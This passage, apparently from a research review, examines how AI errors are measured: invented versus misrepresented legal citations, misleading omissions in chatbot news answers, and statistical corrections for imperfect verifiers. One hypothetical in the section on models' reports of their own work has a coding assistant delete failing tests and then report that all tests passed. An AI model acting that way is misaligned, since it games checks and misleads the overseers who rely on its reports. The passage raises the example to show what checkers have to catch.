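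The judge's strictness makes some of these failures look worse than they are. Its instructions for legal claims, which resemble those for the other subjects, treat partial support as no support, so a claim that is slightly more specific than its source fails along with one that contradicts it. To test the judge, two postgraduates extracted and checked about 120 claims from ten answers to research questions, which took about ten hours because they had to understand the papers first. They agreed with each other on 92.5% of the content verdicts, and the judge's verdicts matched their consensus on 87.9%. On whether the reference was correct, the judge's verdicts matched theirs 97.0% of the time. Many of the content disagreements were about how closely a claim had to follow the source's wording.

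Ten hours for 120 claims is about five minutes each. HalluHard samples up to 1,500 claims for each model on each of these subjects, which would take one person about three working weeks to check at that pace. Researchers without a judge they trust, or the money to run one, will naturally count only the references that don't exist.

All the models in these comparisons came out in 2025, and newer ones may do better on both kinds of failure.

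### Court filings

Courts provide a second set of real examples, in which a person has usually read at least some of the cited sources. In *Mata v. Avianca*, two New York lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the judge asked for copies, they supplied some that ChatGPT had also written. The case ended in June 2023 with a $5,000 penalty.

The standard source on such cases is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. Charlotin labels the false material in each decision as *fabricated*, *false quotes* or *misrepresented*, and counts the items of each kind. "Misrepresented" covers real authorities that do not say what the filing claims. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, whose analysis of the database appears below, mentions another category for cases that a later court has overturned.

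| Case | Fabricated | False quotations | Misrepresented |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* (New York, 2023) | 10 | 1 | 7 |
| *Coomer v. Lindell* (Colorado, 2025) | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| *LaRoche v. Sterett* (Vermont, 2025) | – | 1 | – |
| *Matter of Matos* (New York, 2025) | – | – | 3 |

By 19 October 2026 the database held 2,203 matters. Demir (2026) reports in *Commit or Abstain?* that 933 of them (42%) involved a real authority cited for something it does not support. One entry can carry several labels, as the table shows, so many of those 933 probably involved invented cases as well.

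The 42% figure may be a poor estimate of the share of AI-related legal errors that involve real cases. A decision normally enters the database only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on false material from an AI system, so the court has to notice the error and connect it with AI. Both are easy when a case is invented, because the opposing lawyer can search for it, find nothing, and think of few other explanations for a detailed judgment that no court gave. Errors in describing a real case are harder to notice because someone has to read the case. They are also harder to connect with AI. Lawyers were overstating what precedents support long before chatbots existed, so a judge may reject the argument without asking how it was written.

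This suggests that courts often discover misrepresented authorities only after an invented one makes them suspicious enough to read the rest. The censure in *Matter of Matos* is an exception, since its entry lists only misrepresented cases. But the true proportion of misrepresentation in AI-assisted filings is probably higher than in the database.

Some public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that misleading summaries and wrong interpretations were harder to spot than citation errors. One had asked the AI tools in Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main legal databases, about the insanity defence in Missouri. The answer sounded reasonable and cited a case, but the case did not support it.

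The growth of the database is also hard to interpret. It held 206 cases in July 2025, when Charlotin told reporters he suspected there were "many, many, many more" (MPR News, 2025). By May 2026 it had 1,455. More people are using AI to write filings, but opponents and judges have also learned to check, and Charlotin has had longer to collect examples. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes that "we are only seeing the instances when someone got caught".

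Detection may also affect who appears in the database. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn looked at 114 American cases involving lawyers and found that about 90% of the firms were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers. Large firms may make fewer of these mistakes, or their staff may remove the invented cases before filing. If staff are removing them, we still don't know how accurately the remaining citations describe the law.

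### How a real case ends up supporting the wrong claim

An experiment by Demir shows one way a model can come to cite a real case for a claim that the case doesn't support. Demir used CaseHOLD, a set of passages from American judgments in which the model has to choose which of five legal holdings a cited case stands for. In 1,670 items, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case and added the option "none of these". Six general language models still picked a holding at rates ranging from 38% of those items for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 86% for GPT-4o-mini, an older model. This was a multiple-choice test, and a model drafting a brief can also leave a point unsupported. But the result fits the pattern in HalluHard, where models found a real source and attached a claim that the source didn't support.

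When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if a cheap classification model agreed, wrong citations fell from 18.4% of all items to 9.4%, but the share of items sent unnecessarily to a human reviewer rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

A claim can match the words of its source and still lack support. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) points out that a blog post, a dissenting opinion and a statute do not justify the same kind of legal claim. A model might quote a dissent accurately and present it as the law. A checker who only confirmed that the quotation was on the cited page would pass the claim.

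Automatic checkers do better at catching misrepresentation than one might expect, but they also flag many other passages. Liu and colleagues built a test from 1,300 short legal texts, most of them excerpts from real briefs in which they had planted errors. GPT-5, working through searches step by step, found 83.2% of the misrepresented holdings and 95.2% of the altered quotations, but about three in five of the passages it flagged were not errors the researchers had marked. Planted errors may also be easier to catch than those models make, although some of the misrepresented holdings came from earlier models.

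Wrong page numbers were the hardest category of error, and GPT-5 found only 52.8% of them. For many cases, the page numbering is available only through Westlaw and LexisNexis, which charge for access, and a fifth of the judgments the checkers retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text. The test also included 132 correct citations that a search of CourtListener, a free collection of judgments, did not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as false, and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. Someone without a lawyer or a subscription may be practically unable to check for errors that a law firm could look up in a minute.

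### Why invented citations still matter

Invented citations are relatively easy to catch, better tools are removing them, and most of the remaining errors are of other kinds. Tests and newspapers may therefore pay them too much attention, but these citations do more harm than that suggests. Opponents and judges spend hours searching for cases that don't exist. Pfefferkorn notes that the clients whose lawyers file briefs citing such cases may be facing prison or the loss of their children. People without lawyers, who account for most of the American cases, often can't afford the databases they would need to catch the error.

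Invented sources also get into the records that people use for checking. The judge in *Mata* attached one of the fake decisions to his opinion as an example, with a watermark warning against citing it. Westlaw and Lexis copied the fake decision's full text into their databases, with links to further fake cases, and took several days to remove it.

A real case that a model misdescribes might decide a lawsuit, which an invented case will not do if somebody catches it. Liu and colleagues consider misrepresented content the type of error most likely to distort legal outcomes. If they are right, a count that weights both kinds of error equally, or leaves out misdescribed cases, is a poor measure of how much damage a model's errors do.

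The better argument for counting invented citations is that they are a sign of other faults. Nobody can have read a paper that doesn't exist, so a single invented reference is nearly conclusive evidence that the author did not check that source, and a good reason to distrust the others. The limited evidence on scientific papers is consistent with this. Manuscripts that arXiv rejected had more hallucinated references than those it accepted, even though moderators were not looking for them. In papers with at least one hallucinated reference, both the invented and the real references were skewed towards prominent authors, which suggests that a model had picked many of the real ones too.

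A reference list with no invented titles doesn't show that its author read the works. The author may have been careful, but may also have used a model with web search or filtered out the invented titles. Naser found that a title produced by three or more models matched a real publication 95.6% of the time, compared with 16.5% for a title that only one model gave. An author can therefore get a list of mostly real works by keeping only the titles that several models produce, without opening a single paper.

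Removing a fabricated citation can also leave the false claim in place. According to Vaquill, which sells legal data, someone in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* deleted fake cases from a filing but kept the statements of law they had supposedly supported. The court held that this corrected nothing and called it a cover-up. A program that counted invented citations would have scored the edited filing as an improvement.

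## Errors of omission, emphasis and vagueness

A false statement of law becomes harder to check if someone deletes the fake case cited for it, because the reader no longer has a case to look up. Many misleading answers contain no names or numbers to check, or only correct ones.

### Examples from answers about the news

BBC/EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) contains many real cases of these errors. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news and graded the answers. They collected the answers in May and June 2025, so current assistants may make fewer such errors.

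The Belgian broadcaster VRT asked ChatGPT whether climate change was getting better. ChatGPT answered that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, which is about 11%. The only false word in that answer is "analysed", because the source had recorded 219 disasters but had enough information to investigate only 29. Climate change had intensified 25 of those 29, or 86%. The 86% might not hold for the other 190 disasters, but a reader who knew that only 29 were investigated would come to nearly the opposite conclusion. A verifier that matches figures would probably accept ChatGPT's claim, since both of its numbers are in the source.

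True statements can also mislead because of where they appear. When the Italian broadcaster Rai asked how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, Perplexity gave a range of 10,000 to 100,000 and added that nobody had officially confirmed these figures. The US Geological Survey had published that range, and it was unconfirmed. But it came from a forecasting model that the agency ran just after the earthquake, and the model gave the range a probability of only 35%. As an answer to Rai's question, it reads like an unofficial death toll. Checking each claim separately from the question can confirm that the estimate exists without showing that it doesn't answer what Rai asked.

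When the German broadcaster ZDF asked Copilot whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Copilot's answer falsely suggested that Musk had resigned as an adviser to Donald Trump because of the controversy over the salute. The resignation and the controversy were both real. Since Copilot never stated the connection, an extraction program would have no causal claim to pass to the verifier.

Gemini told the Swedish broadcaster SVT that "many commentators, including SVT" believed Viktor Orbán was gradually dismantling liberal democracy in Hungary. SVT objected that it had not, as a company, criticised Orbán. A verifier can check the claim about SVT, but "many commentators" is too vague to check. The verifier would easily find critics of Orbán and accept the claim, whether those critics were most of the people who write about Hungary or a small minority. The Georgian broadcaster GPB listed "fabricated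 or assumed consensus" among the common faults of ChatGPT and Gemini.

Other answers are too vague to refute. The Belgian broadcaster RTBF asked whether to worry about bird flu, and Copilot replied that outbreaks in mammals had doubled, which was "worrying" and "could have implications for animal and human health". It did not explain how the virus spreads or whether people might catch it. No evidence could refute the statement about implications. VeriScore's extractor would probably keep only the claim that outbreaks had doubled. If that claim is right, the answer scores 100% even though it does not answer RTBF's question.

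### How often people and models notice an omission

Collected examples can't show how many such errors people miss. To measure that, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted faults in explanations for their paper *Critical or Compliant?*. They used 400 scenarios, each with a picture and a short description of a social situation. For each scenario, a version of GPT-4 explained step by step whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the researchers checked that the explanations had no faults before planting any.

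A program then looked for a sentence that the verdict depended on. It created an omission by deleting the sentence and smoothing over the gap, a contradiction by rewriting the sentence to deny its main point, and a hallucination by adding a plausible detail that was in neither the picture nor the description. Annotators reviewed 120 of the altered explanations and found the intended fault in 95.8% of them.

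Each of 800 people recruited online read one explanation and reported whether it contained a factual or logical error. The researchers also gave the explanations to language models, using three sets of instructions. The first contained the same general question the people were asked, the second defined the three kinds of fault, and the third added an instruction to check for a missing premise. The table shows how often people and models reported an error.

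| Explanation | People | Model, general question | Model, faults defined | Model, told to look for omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault (false alarms) | 15.5% | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| Omission | 39.4% | 31% | 79% | 90% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 75% | 98% | 82% |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 82% | 99% | 80% |

People reported an error in 39.4% of the explanations with an omission, but they also reported one in 15.5% of the explanations without errors, so some of the reports on omissions were probably lucky guesses. In a separate comparison, six models detected between 30% and 68% of omissions and between 70% and 94% of contradictions. Asking again helped little, since when the researchers repeated the test five times on a smaller set, the model caught every contradiction every time but missed 58% of the omissions all five times.

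Park and colleagues suggest that omissions are the hardest to find because nothing on the page shows them. A reader can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences, or a hallucination by looking at the picture, but can notice a missing step only by working out independently what the argument needed. Some readers may also have thought the deleted step too obvious to mention. If so, some of the missed omissions were not real failures, and the true gap between omissions and the other faults is smaller than it appears in the table.

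An extra instruction to look for omissions helped a model find more of them but also increased its false alarms. Suppose the model checks 1,000 explanations, of which 100 have an omission and the rest have no fault. Given only definitions of the faults, it would catch 79 omissions and raise 180 false alarms. With the extra instruction, it would catch 90 omissions and raise 450 false alarms. Someone would therefore have to review 270 more false alarms to find 11 more omissions. The extra instruction also made the model worse at finding the other two faults.

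Defining the faults in the instructions raised detection of omissions from 31% to 79% without increasing false alarms. Park and colleagues point out that this helps only if whoever writes the instructions already suspects the kind of error involved. That requirement seems modest, since a general list of three faults produced most of the improvement. However, the list matched the planted errors exactly and would fit real errors less well.

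People who miss an omission often go on to trust the answer. In the paper's two sets of figures, people missed an omission and also strongly agreed with or trusted the model in 27.5% to 42% of cases, compared with 9% to 14.5% for other faults. Tone may also matter, since people reported errors in 50.4% of explanations with hedged wording and 40.5% of those with confident wording. These averages appear to include the faultless explanations, so part of the drop may reflect fewer false alarms.

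Park and colleagues also conclude, on weaker evidence, that omissions are the most common fault in unaltered explanations. Their AI judge found a fault in 19% to 26% of GPT-5.2's explanations, depending on the prompt. With the same definitions, the judge had reported faults in 20% of explanations that had none. Annotators agreed with 92% of the judge's labels in a sample, but some of the omissions it counted could still be false alarms.

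### Scores that ignore the main point

In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with ordinary factual questions instead of moral judgements about pictures, using answers of the kind that FActScore was designed to grade. They had GPT-4o write a paragraph in reply to each of 6,733 questions from six existing datasets. GPT-4o then made two altered versions of each paragraph, one without the most important piece of information and one with that information falsified.

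One question asks which tribe Geronimo belonged to. The first sentence of the original answer says he was a leader of the Apache. The first altered version drops that sentence and keeps the rest, about his role as a warrior and a symbol of resistance. The remaining text could all be true, but it no longer answers the question. The second altered version instead changes "Apache" to "Sioux".

Removing the key fact had almost no effect on factual precision. For open-ended requests such as biographies, precision fell from 83.62% to 83.58%. For questions with a single answer, it rose from 82.58% to 82.75%.

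This follows from the formula. If an answer contains 22 claims and 18 are supported, precision is 18/22, or 82%. Removing one supported claim makes it 17/21, or 81%. The altered answers to single-answer questions lost more, about five claims on average, because GPT-4o often cut a whole sentence. But the lost claims were about as accurate as the rest, so the ratio stayed the same. Falsifying one supported claim makes precision 17/22, or 77%, a drop close to the one Wanner and colleagues measured. A wrong answer to the question therefore lowers the score no more than a wrong detail about Geronimo's later life.

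Their alternative has a language model label each claim as vital, okay or less important for answering the question, regardless of whether it is true. They then calculate precision for the vital claims only. They also measure coverage, the share of facts on a reference list that the answer contains. A program compiles this list from documents about the subject and marks the vital facts. The table shows results for questions with a single answer.

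| Measure | Original answer | Key fact missing | Key fact false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, all claims | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Precision, vital claims | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Coverage, all reference facts | 27.7% | 19.1% | 23.5% |
| Coverage, vital reference facts | 52.4% | 27.5% | 36.7% |
| Answers with any vital claim wrong | 45.0% | 42.2% | 89.5% |
| Answers missing any vital reference fact | 54.3% | 68.1% | 68.5% |

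Weighting claims by importance makes precision much better at detecting a false key fact, but it doesn't help detect a missing one because there is no claim to weight. Only the coverage measures detect omissions, and they need a list of what the answer should have contained. For the reply about Ardenby, that list would include the nine bankruptcies only if one of the documents mentioned them.

Coverage also works better for comparing averages than for judging a single answer. More than half of the unaltered answers lacked at least one vital fact, so a warning that something vital is missing would apply to most answers, including good ones. The problem is worse for open-ended requests, where 87.2% of the unaltered answers lacked a vital fact, compared with 91.2% after GPT-4o removed one. A list for a biography has about ten vital facts, and few paragraphs contain them all.

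An answer that omits the main claim can still contain other claims labelled vital, so checking for an absence of vital claims won't reliably detect the omission. The check works for one of the paper's examples, but the altered answers to single-answer questions still had 3.6 vital claims on average, compared with 4.3 in the originals. The labelling model apparently labels other claims as vital when the main one is missing.

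GPT-4o wrote the answers, altered them, ranked the claims and judged them, so the whole experiment depends on GPT-4o's ranking of what matters. Wanner and colleagues suggest that the weights may depend on the subject and on what users want, but leave open who should set them. Weights are easy to set for a question about how many planets there are, but harder for one about Mill Street, because a shopkeeper and a councillor who both ask it might want quite different facts.

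### How journalists and fact-checkers grade context

Human reviewers can judge an answer as a whole instead of adding up its claims. In the BBC/EBU study, journalists graded 2,709 answers to 30 common questions, such as "Why did Justin Trudeau resign?", and marked problems of each kind as absent, minor or significant. At least one significant problem appeared in 45% of the answers. The last two columns below show the lowest and highest rates among the 23 sets of grades. Each broadcaster has one set, except Finland's Yle, which has two because it tested two languages.

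| Significant problem with | Answers affected | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | 31% | 14% | 51% |
| Accuracy, including quotations | 20% | 8% | 40% |
| Context | 14% | 4% | 24% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6% | 1% | 17% |
| Editorialising | 6% | 2% | 15% |

"Context" means the answer lacked facts or viewpoints that a non-expert would need in order to understand it. "Editorialising" means the assistant added a value judgement that readers might attribute to the broadcaster. The 6% covers only answers that referred to the broadcaster's content.

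An answer could have several problems, so adding the percentages could count it more than once. At least 14% of the answers, and at most about a quarter, had a significant problem in at least one of the last three rows. These faults were roughly as common as significant problems with accuracy. The accuracy row also includes some hard-to-check errors, since journalists used it for false causes and distorted descriptions of events.

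Sourcing problems were the most common, partly because of Gemini, which had them in 72% of its answers. No other assistant exceeded 24%. Some of these problems were very easy to spot, such as a complete lack of links.

Copilot's results show how much a ranking can depend on which errors a test counts. Copilot used the fewest direct quotations, and only 4% of its answers with quotations had a significant problem with them, the lowest rate of the four assistants. But it had the highest rate of problems with context, at 23% compared with about 10% for the others. SVT suggests that this is because Copilot wrote the shortest answers.

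The BBC had run a smaller version of the study six months earlier. By the BBC's own grades alone, significant problems with accuracy fell from 31% to 25% of answers, problems with context from 22% to 13%, and opinions presented as fact from 12% to 3%. The harder-to-check faults fell faster than the inaccuracies. But this is weak evidence of a trend, because the two rounds covered only 362 and 237 answers and used different questions and, in some cases, different versions of the assistants.

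Grading of this kind is slow, and some journalists needed several hours for a single answer. The broadcasters also have a reason to grade strictly, since assistants compete with them for readers and can damage their reputations by misquoting them. However, readers can judge the grading for themselves from the many published examples.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has also begun to grade more than plain errors. In an earlier trial about false claims circulating online, it counted 39 major errors in five months. For instance, most of the models it asked wrongly said that an AI-generated picture of an aeroplane window was real. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from its new benchmark, staff put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. They graded the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which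 includes balance on democratically important questions.

Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the central piece of misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But one recurring weakness was that several models omitted differences between the rules in England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and gave the rule for one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. A verifier that found the English rule on a government website would accept such an answer, but someone in Scotland could act on the wrong rule.

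Full Fact could identify these omissions because its staff had written benchmark answers to compare the replies with. Once an expert has decided which caveats matter, a missing caveat is about as easy to find as a wrong date. But this expert work limits the size of the test, and SimpleQA has almost 200 times as many questions.

Asking a chatbot the same question every day also reveals some errors, even without a reference answer. If it gives two incompatible answers about a rule that hasn't changed, at least one must be wrong. But this check would miss a caveat that the chatbot leaves out every day.

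### What a model says about its own work

Models also make claims about what they have done. A coding assistant might report, "I ran the tests and they all passed." A verifier that relies on web search can't check this, but one with access to the log of the commands the assistant ran can do so in seconds.

A checker who has the log still has to look for what a statement leaves out. Suppose the assistant ran the tests, saw three fail, deleted those three, ran the rest and reported that all the tests passed. That would be true of the final run, and a checker who looked only at that run would accept it. The report would mislead because it omits the deletions, which a checker would find only by reading further back in the log.

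Assistants that answer questions about the news make similar claims when they describe their sources. Gemini attributed its points about Orbán to SVT's reporting, but the link beside its conclusion led to the Center for American Progress, an American think tank. Across the BBC/EBU study, 15% of answers named a broadcaster as the source of some information without linking to anything. A record of the pages the assistant had opened would show whether it had read the broadcaster's article, but readers normally don't have one, and neither did the journalists.

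An explanation of how a model reached its verdict is even harder to check, because the log contains the explanation but doesn't show whether it describes the computation that produced the verdict. Park and colleagues tested only whether readers noticed faults in the explanation as written.

### Errors or matters of judgement?

An answer marked as lacking context may only be one that the grader would have written differently, and some of the BBC/EBU grades look like this. The Dutch broadcaster NOS/NPO objected when ChatGPT described measures against climate change as "positive steps", and the German broadcaster ARD objected to Gemini's statement that limiting the rise in temperatures was "crucial". Neither phrase is a factual error. The broadcasters have a duty to be impartial and worried that readers would attribute these views to them. Someone who only wants to know about the climate might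 not mind, so the 6% figure for editorialising shouldn't count as a rate of false statements.

The differences between broadcasters also seem to support the objection, but they may have other causes. One broadcaster found opinion presented as fact in 1% of answers, and another in 17%. Rates of accuracy problems also varied widely, from 8% to 40%, though few people would call accuracy a matter of taste. Each set of grades covered only about 120 answers, and the assistants may have done worse in some languages. BBC/EBU also acknowledge that the broadcasters may have interpreted the scale differently, despite efforts to prevent this.

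Other cases are less a matter of taste. After reading ChatGPT's answer about extreme weather, most people would presumably believe that climate change had worsened about one in nine of the disasters that scientists had analysed, when the true figure is six in seven. A test could measure this directly by asking readers a factual question after they read the answer and comparing their replies with those of people who also saw the missing fact. An answer that leaves most readers with a false belief has misled them, even if a verifier accepts every sentence.

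Such a test wouldn't work for every complaint about context. Copilot answered a Czech question about China's exports using an article about a radio debate, and reported only one of the two opposing views. Whether that is a serious fault depends partly on how strong the other side's case was, and no single factual question would settle it. The Media and Journalism Research Center's *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human Rights Topics* reports expert assessments of eight chatbots across 15 countries, with separate scores for factuality, neutrality, balance and tone. Readers who regard balance as a matter of opinion can ignore that score and still use the one for factuality.

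## Estimating how many errors the checks miss

A test's error rate includes the errors that the test catches and any true claims that it flags by mistake. How close this comes to the real rate depends on which types of claim the text contains, how often each type is false and how well the test catches each type:

*F* = Σ (*w* × *e* × *s*) + *A*

*F* is the flagged rate, the share of all claims that the test marks as errors. For each type of claim, *w* is its share of the text, *e* is its error rate and *s* is the test's sensitivity, the share of real errors that it flags. Σ adds up the products of *w*, *e* and *s* over all the types. *A* is the share of all claims that are false alarms.

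Suppose a set of answers contains 10,000 claims. A fifth are checkable claims, such as names and dates, and the test catches 95% of the errors among them. The rest are explanations and generalisations, and the test catches only 20% of the errors among those. In both groups 5% of the claims are false, and the test never flags a true claim as false.

| | Checkable claims | Hard-to-check claims | All claims |
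|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| False | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| False and flagged | 95 | 80 | 175 |
| False and missed | 5 | 320 | 325 |

The measured error rate is 1.75%, but the real rate is 5%. Nearly all of the missing 3.25 percentage points come from errors in the explanations and generalisations. Checkable errors make up 54% of the flagged errors but only 20% of all errors, so a developer who read the results would probably spend too much effort on names and dates.

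These numbers are invented, and nobody could work them out from the flagged rate alone. The flagged rate would also be 1.75% if 10% of the hard-to-check claims were false and the test caught only a tenth of those errors, but the real error rate would then be 9%.

False alarms can make a poor test look accurate. If the test in the example also flagged 3.4% of the true claims, it would give almost exactly the correct error rate of 5%, but about 65% of its flags would be wrong and it would still miss 325 errors. Mistakes also partly cancelled out in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which tested whether models recommend items missing from a shop's or film site's catalogue. The AI judge made 24 mistakes on the labelled titles, 16 in one direction and 8 in the other, which changed the overall rate by only four percentage points.

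No study gives a general hidden error rate for language models. Researchers counting invented references in scientific papers could use the years before ChatGPT as a baseline, but there is no comparable baseline for false explanations. Researchers can still estimate the hidden rate for a particular test if they make some assumptions.

### Correcting for the verifier's mistakes

Doctors have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to find out how common a disease is. In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction that needs two facts about the test, its sensitivity (*Se*) and its specificity (*Sp*), the share of true claims that it correctly passes. If the real error rate is *e*, the flagged rate is

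*F* = *Se* × *e* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *e*)

and rearranging this gives

*e* = (*F* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

The test in the example caught 175 of 500 errors, so its overall sensitivity is 35%. It raised no false alarms, so its specificity is 100%, and the formula gives an error rate of 1.75% / 0.35, or 5%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction for language models that grade answers. In one example, a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. It overstates a model's accuracy if the true figure is below 75% and understates it if the true figure is higher, so uncorrected scores make good and bad models look more alike than they are. To measure the judge's two rates, people have to label a sample of answers that the judge has also graded. If this judge accepts half of the answers and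 people label 200, of which half are correct, the paper's formula gives a 95% confidence interval about 21 percentage points wide, which is too wide to separate most competing models.

When the error rate is low, the correction is especially sensitive to small mistakes in measuring specificity. In the version of the example with false alarms, the specificity is 96.6%. If researchers measured it as 98%, the corrected error rate would be 9%, and if they measured it as 95%, the corrected rate would be about zero. To distinguish between these two specificities, researchers need several hundred claims that people have confirmed to be true. For the same reason, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), a paper on content moderation, recommends spending most of the checking budget on items that do not break the rules.

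The recommendation study had too few labels to correct its hallucination rates for films reliably. It estimated specificity from three labelled titles, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. For Amazon products, the corrected rates were between 44.4% and 65.4%, depending on the model.

The correction also fails when a test flags nothing. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a chatbot that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Its automatic quality check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but a human reviewer confirmed 23 defects in them. No correction can recover those defects from a flagged rate of zero. The check responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules. An AI judge often identified problems, but its notes never reached the check.

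In another batch, the check caught two of nine recurring problems. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if a check this weak flagged 10% of conversations, between 29% and 56% of all conversations would have defects. They present this as an illustration because they did not measure the check's specificity, and they measured its sensitivity on recurring problems, not single conversations. Also, many of the defects were not false statements. For example, the chatbot sometimes failed to place an order that the customer had confirmed.

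A more basic problem is that sensitivity depends on the type of claim. Suppose researchers measured the sensitivity of the test in the example only on names and dates, where the right answers are easy to get. They would use 95% in the formula and adjust the 1.75% to 1.84%, a correction that would look careful but still leave out nearly all of the hidden errors.

An overall sensitivity that is correct for one model can also give the wrong error rate for another. If a second model also had a 5% error rate but half of its claims were checkable, the test would flag 2.9% of all its claims. Dividing by the first model's 35% sensitivity gives 8.2%, so the second model would look much worse even though the two were equally accurate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) states that researchers can reuse a judge's error rates for other models only if the judge behaves the same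 way on all of them. Estimating a separate sensitivity for each type of claim would help, but it requires many explanations that someone has already judged correctly.

### Counting undecidable claims both ways

A researcher can bound the error rate without knowing the checks' sensitivity. Counting every undecidable claim as true gives the lowest possible rate, and counting them all as false gives the highest. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) provides suitable data from experiments in which six AI agents answered questions and read one another's replies. Of 85,022 claims, the checks found support for 77,293, classed 5,540 as false and could not settle 2,189.

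- If all the unsettled claims are true, the error rate is 5,540 / 85,022, or 6.5%.
- If they are all false, it is 7,729 / 85,022, or 9.1%.

Neither figure describes ordinary use, because many of the questions were designed to invite misconceptions and some experiments deliberately fed false claims to the agents.

The range is narrow because the checks left few claims unsettled, and a verifier may leave few unsettled just by deciding quickly. The same calculation gives a wider range, 13% to 42%, for the Japanese benchmark, where annotators found evidence against 13.1% of claims and could not settle 29.2%.

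These bounds hold only if the verifier was right about every claim it settled. The review of the cardiology system estimated that 3.2% of the claims its verifier accepted were wrong. If the same share of Jamshidi's supported claims were wrong, about 2,470 more claims would be false, and the error rate would be at least 9.4%, which is above the upper bound. Correct claims that the verifier marked as false would lower the rate. The bounds also leave out anything that was never extracted as a claim.

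Two estimates of an error rate can agree and both be too low if they leave out the same difficult cases. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) estimated the share of wrong reference answers in a test of medical calculations. An audit put it at 26.6%, and a recalculation by AI agents put it at 27.3%. But the agents could not agree on 160 of the 1,047 items, and the 27.3% in effect counts all of those reference answers as correct. If all 160 were wrong, the share would be 42.6%. According to the paper, the true figure is probably higher than its estimate because the items left out were the hard ones.

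### Comparing two reviewers

*Cardinalities in proofreading* (2025) analyses a method suggested by the mathematician George Pólya for estimating how many misprints two proofreaders have both missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 40 errors and another finds 30, including 20 that the first also found. The second reviewer has found half of the first reviewer's 40. If the second reviewer has also found half of all the errors, there are 60 in total. Together the two have found 50 different errors, which leaves an estimated 10 that both missed. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two counts divided by the number of errors both reviewers found.

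Biologists use the same calculation, called capture-recapture, to count animals. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace it to an 1896 estimate of the fish migrating into a Danish fjord. They also show that the usual formulas often underestimate the total, even when the two searches are independent.

The method assumes that whether one reviewer finds an error has no bearing on whether the other does. This is rarely true of errors in text, because a wrong date is easy for both reviewers to catch and a subtly false explanation is hard for both. The next table uses the 500 errors from the first example. Each reviewer has a 95% chance of catching a checkable error and a 20% chance of catching a hard-to-check one, and their catches are independent within each type.

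| | Checkable errors | Hard-to-check errors | Both types together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real number | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Found by each reviewer | 95 | 80 | 175 |
| Found by both | 90 | 16 | 106 |
| Estimated total | 100 | 400 | about 290 |

The reviewers find so many of the same easy errors that both seem more thorough than they are. Together they find 244 errors, and the method suggests that about 45 remain, when 256 actually do. Estimating easy and hard errors separately gives the right total here, but only because every hard error had some chance of being found. If there were another 100 errors that neither reviewer could recognise, the counts of errors found would be the same.

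False alarms instead make the estimate too high. If 10 of the first reviewer's 40 errors and 5 of the second's 30 were not errors at all, and the reviewers shared none of these mistakes, the estimate should be 37 or 38 instead of 60. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) compares this to wildlife surveys that identify animals from genetic samples. A laboratory mistake creates a "ghost" animal that never appears in another sample, which makes the population look larger than it is.

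Zhang and colleagues did not use this method in their coffee study, but it can be applied to their figures. Two annotators independently read 80 conversations without seeing the judge's verdicts. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common. The formula gives a total of about 17 conversations with defects, of which the annotators had found 16. But both annotators worked from the same transcripts and the same written definitions of a defect, so they would probably both have missed a problem that the definitions did not cover.

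A second reviewer should therefore work differently from the first. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested this on a related problem, estimating how many of AI agents' actions were missing from logs. When two logs of the same kind lost records in the same outages, the 95% confidence interval contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs, and the estimate was on average 54 actions too low. When Theodoro combined the two logs into one list and compared it with a record of what the agents had changed, the interval contained the true number in 269 of the 277 runs. For factual errors, a subject specialist and a program that opens every cited source would be a better pair than two people with the same search engine.

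Two runs of the same language model would be a poor pair of checks because their judgements are likely to be correlated. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had seven models judge the same 250 items repeatedly and found strong correlations between the repeated judgements in every setting. Theodoro also mentions a project that used several AI judges to estimate the number of wrong labels in a dataset. The project's intervals were valid but too wide to be more useful than a simple count.

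### Planting errors

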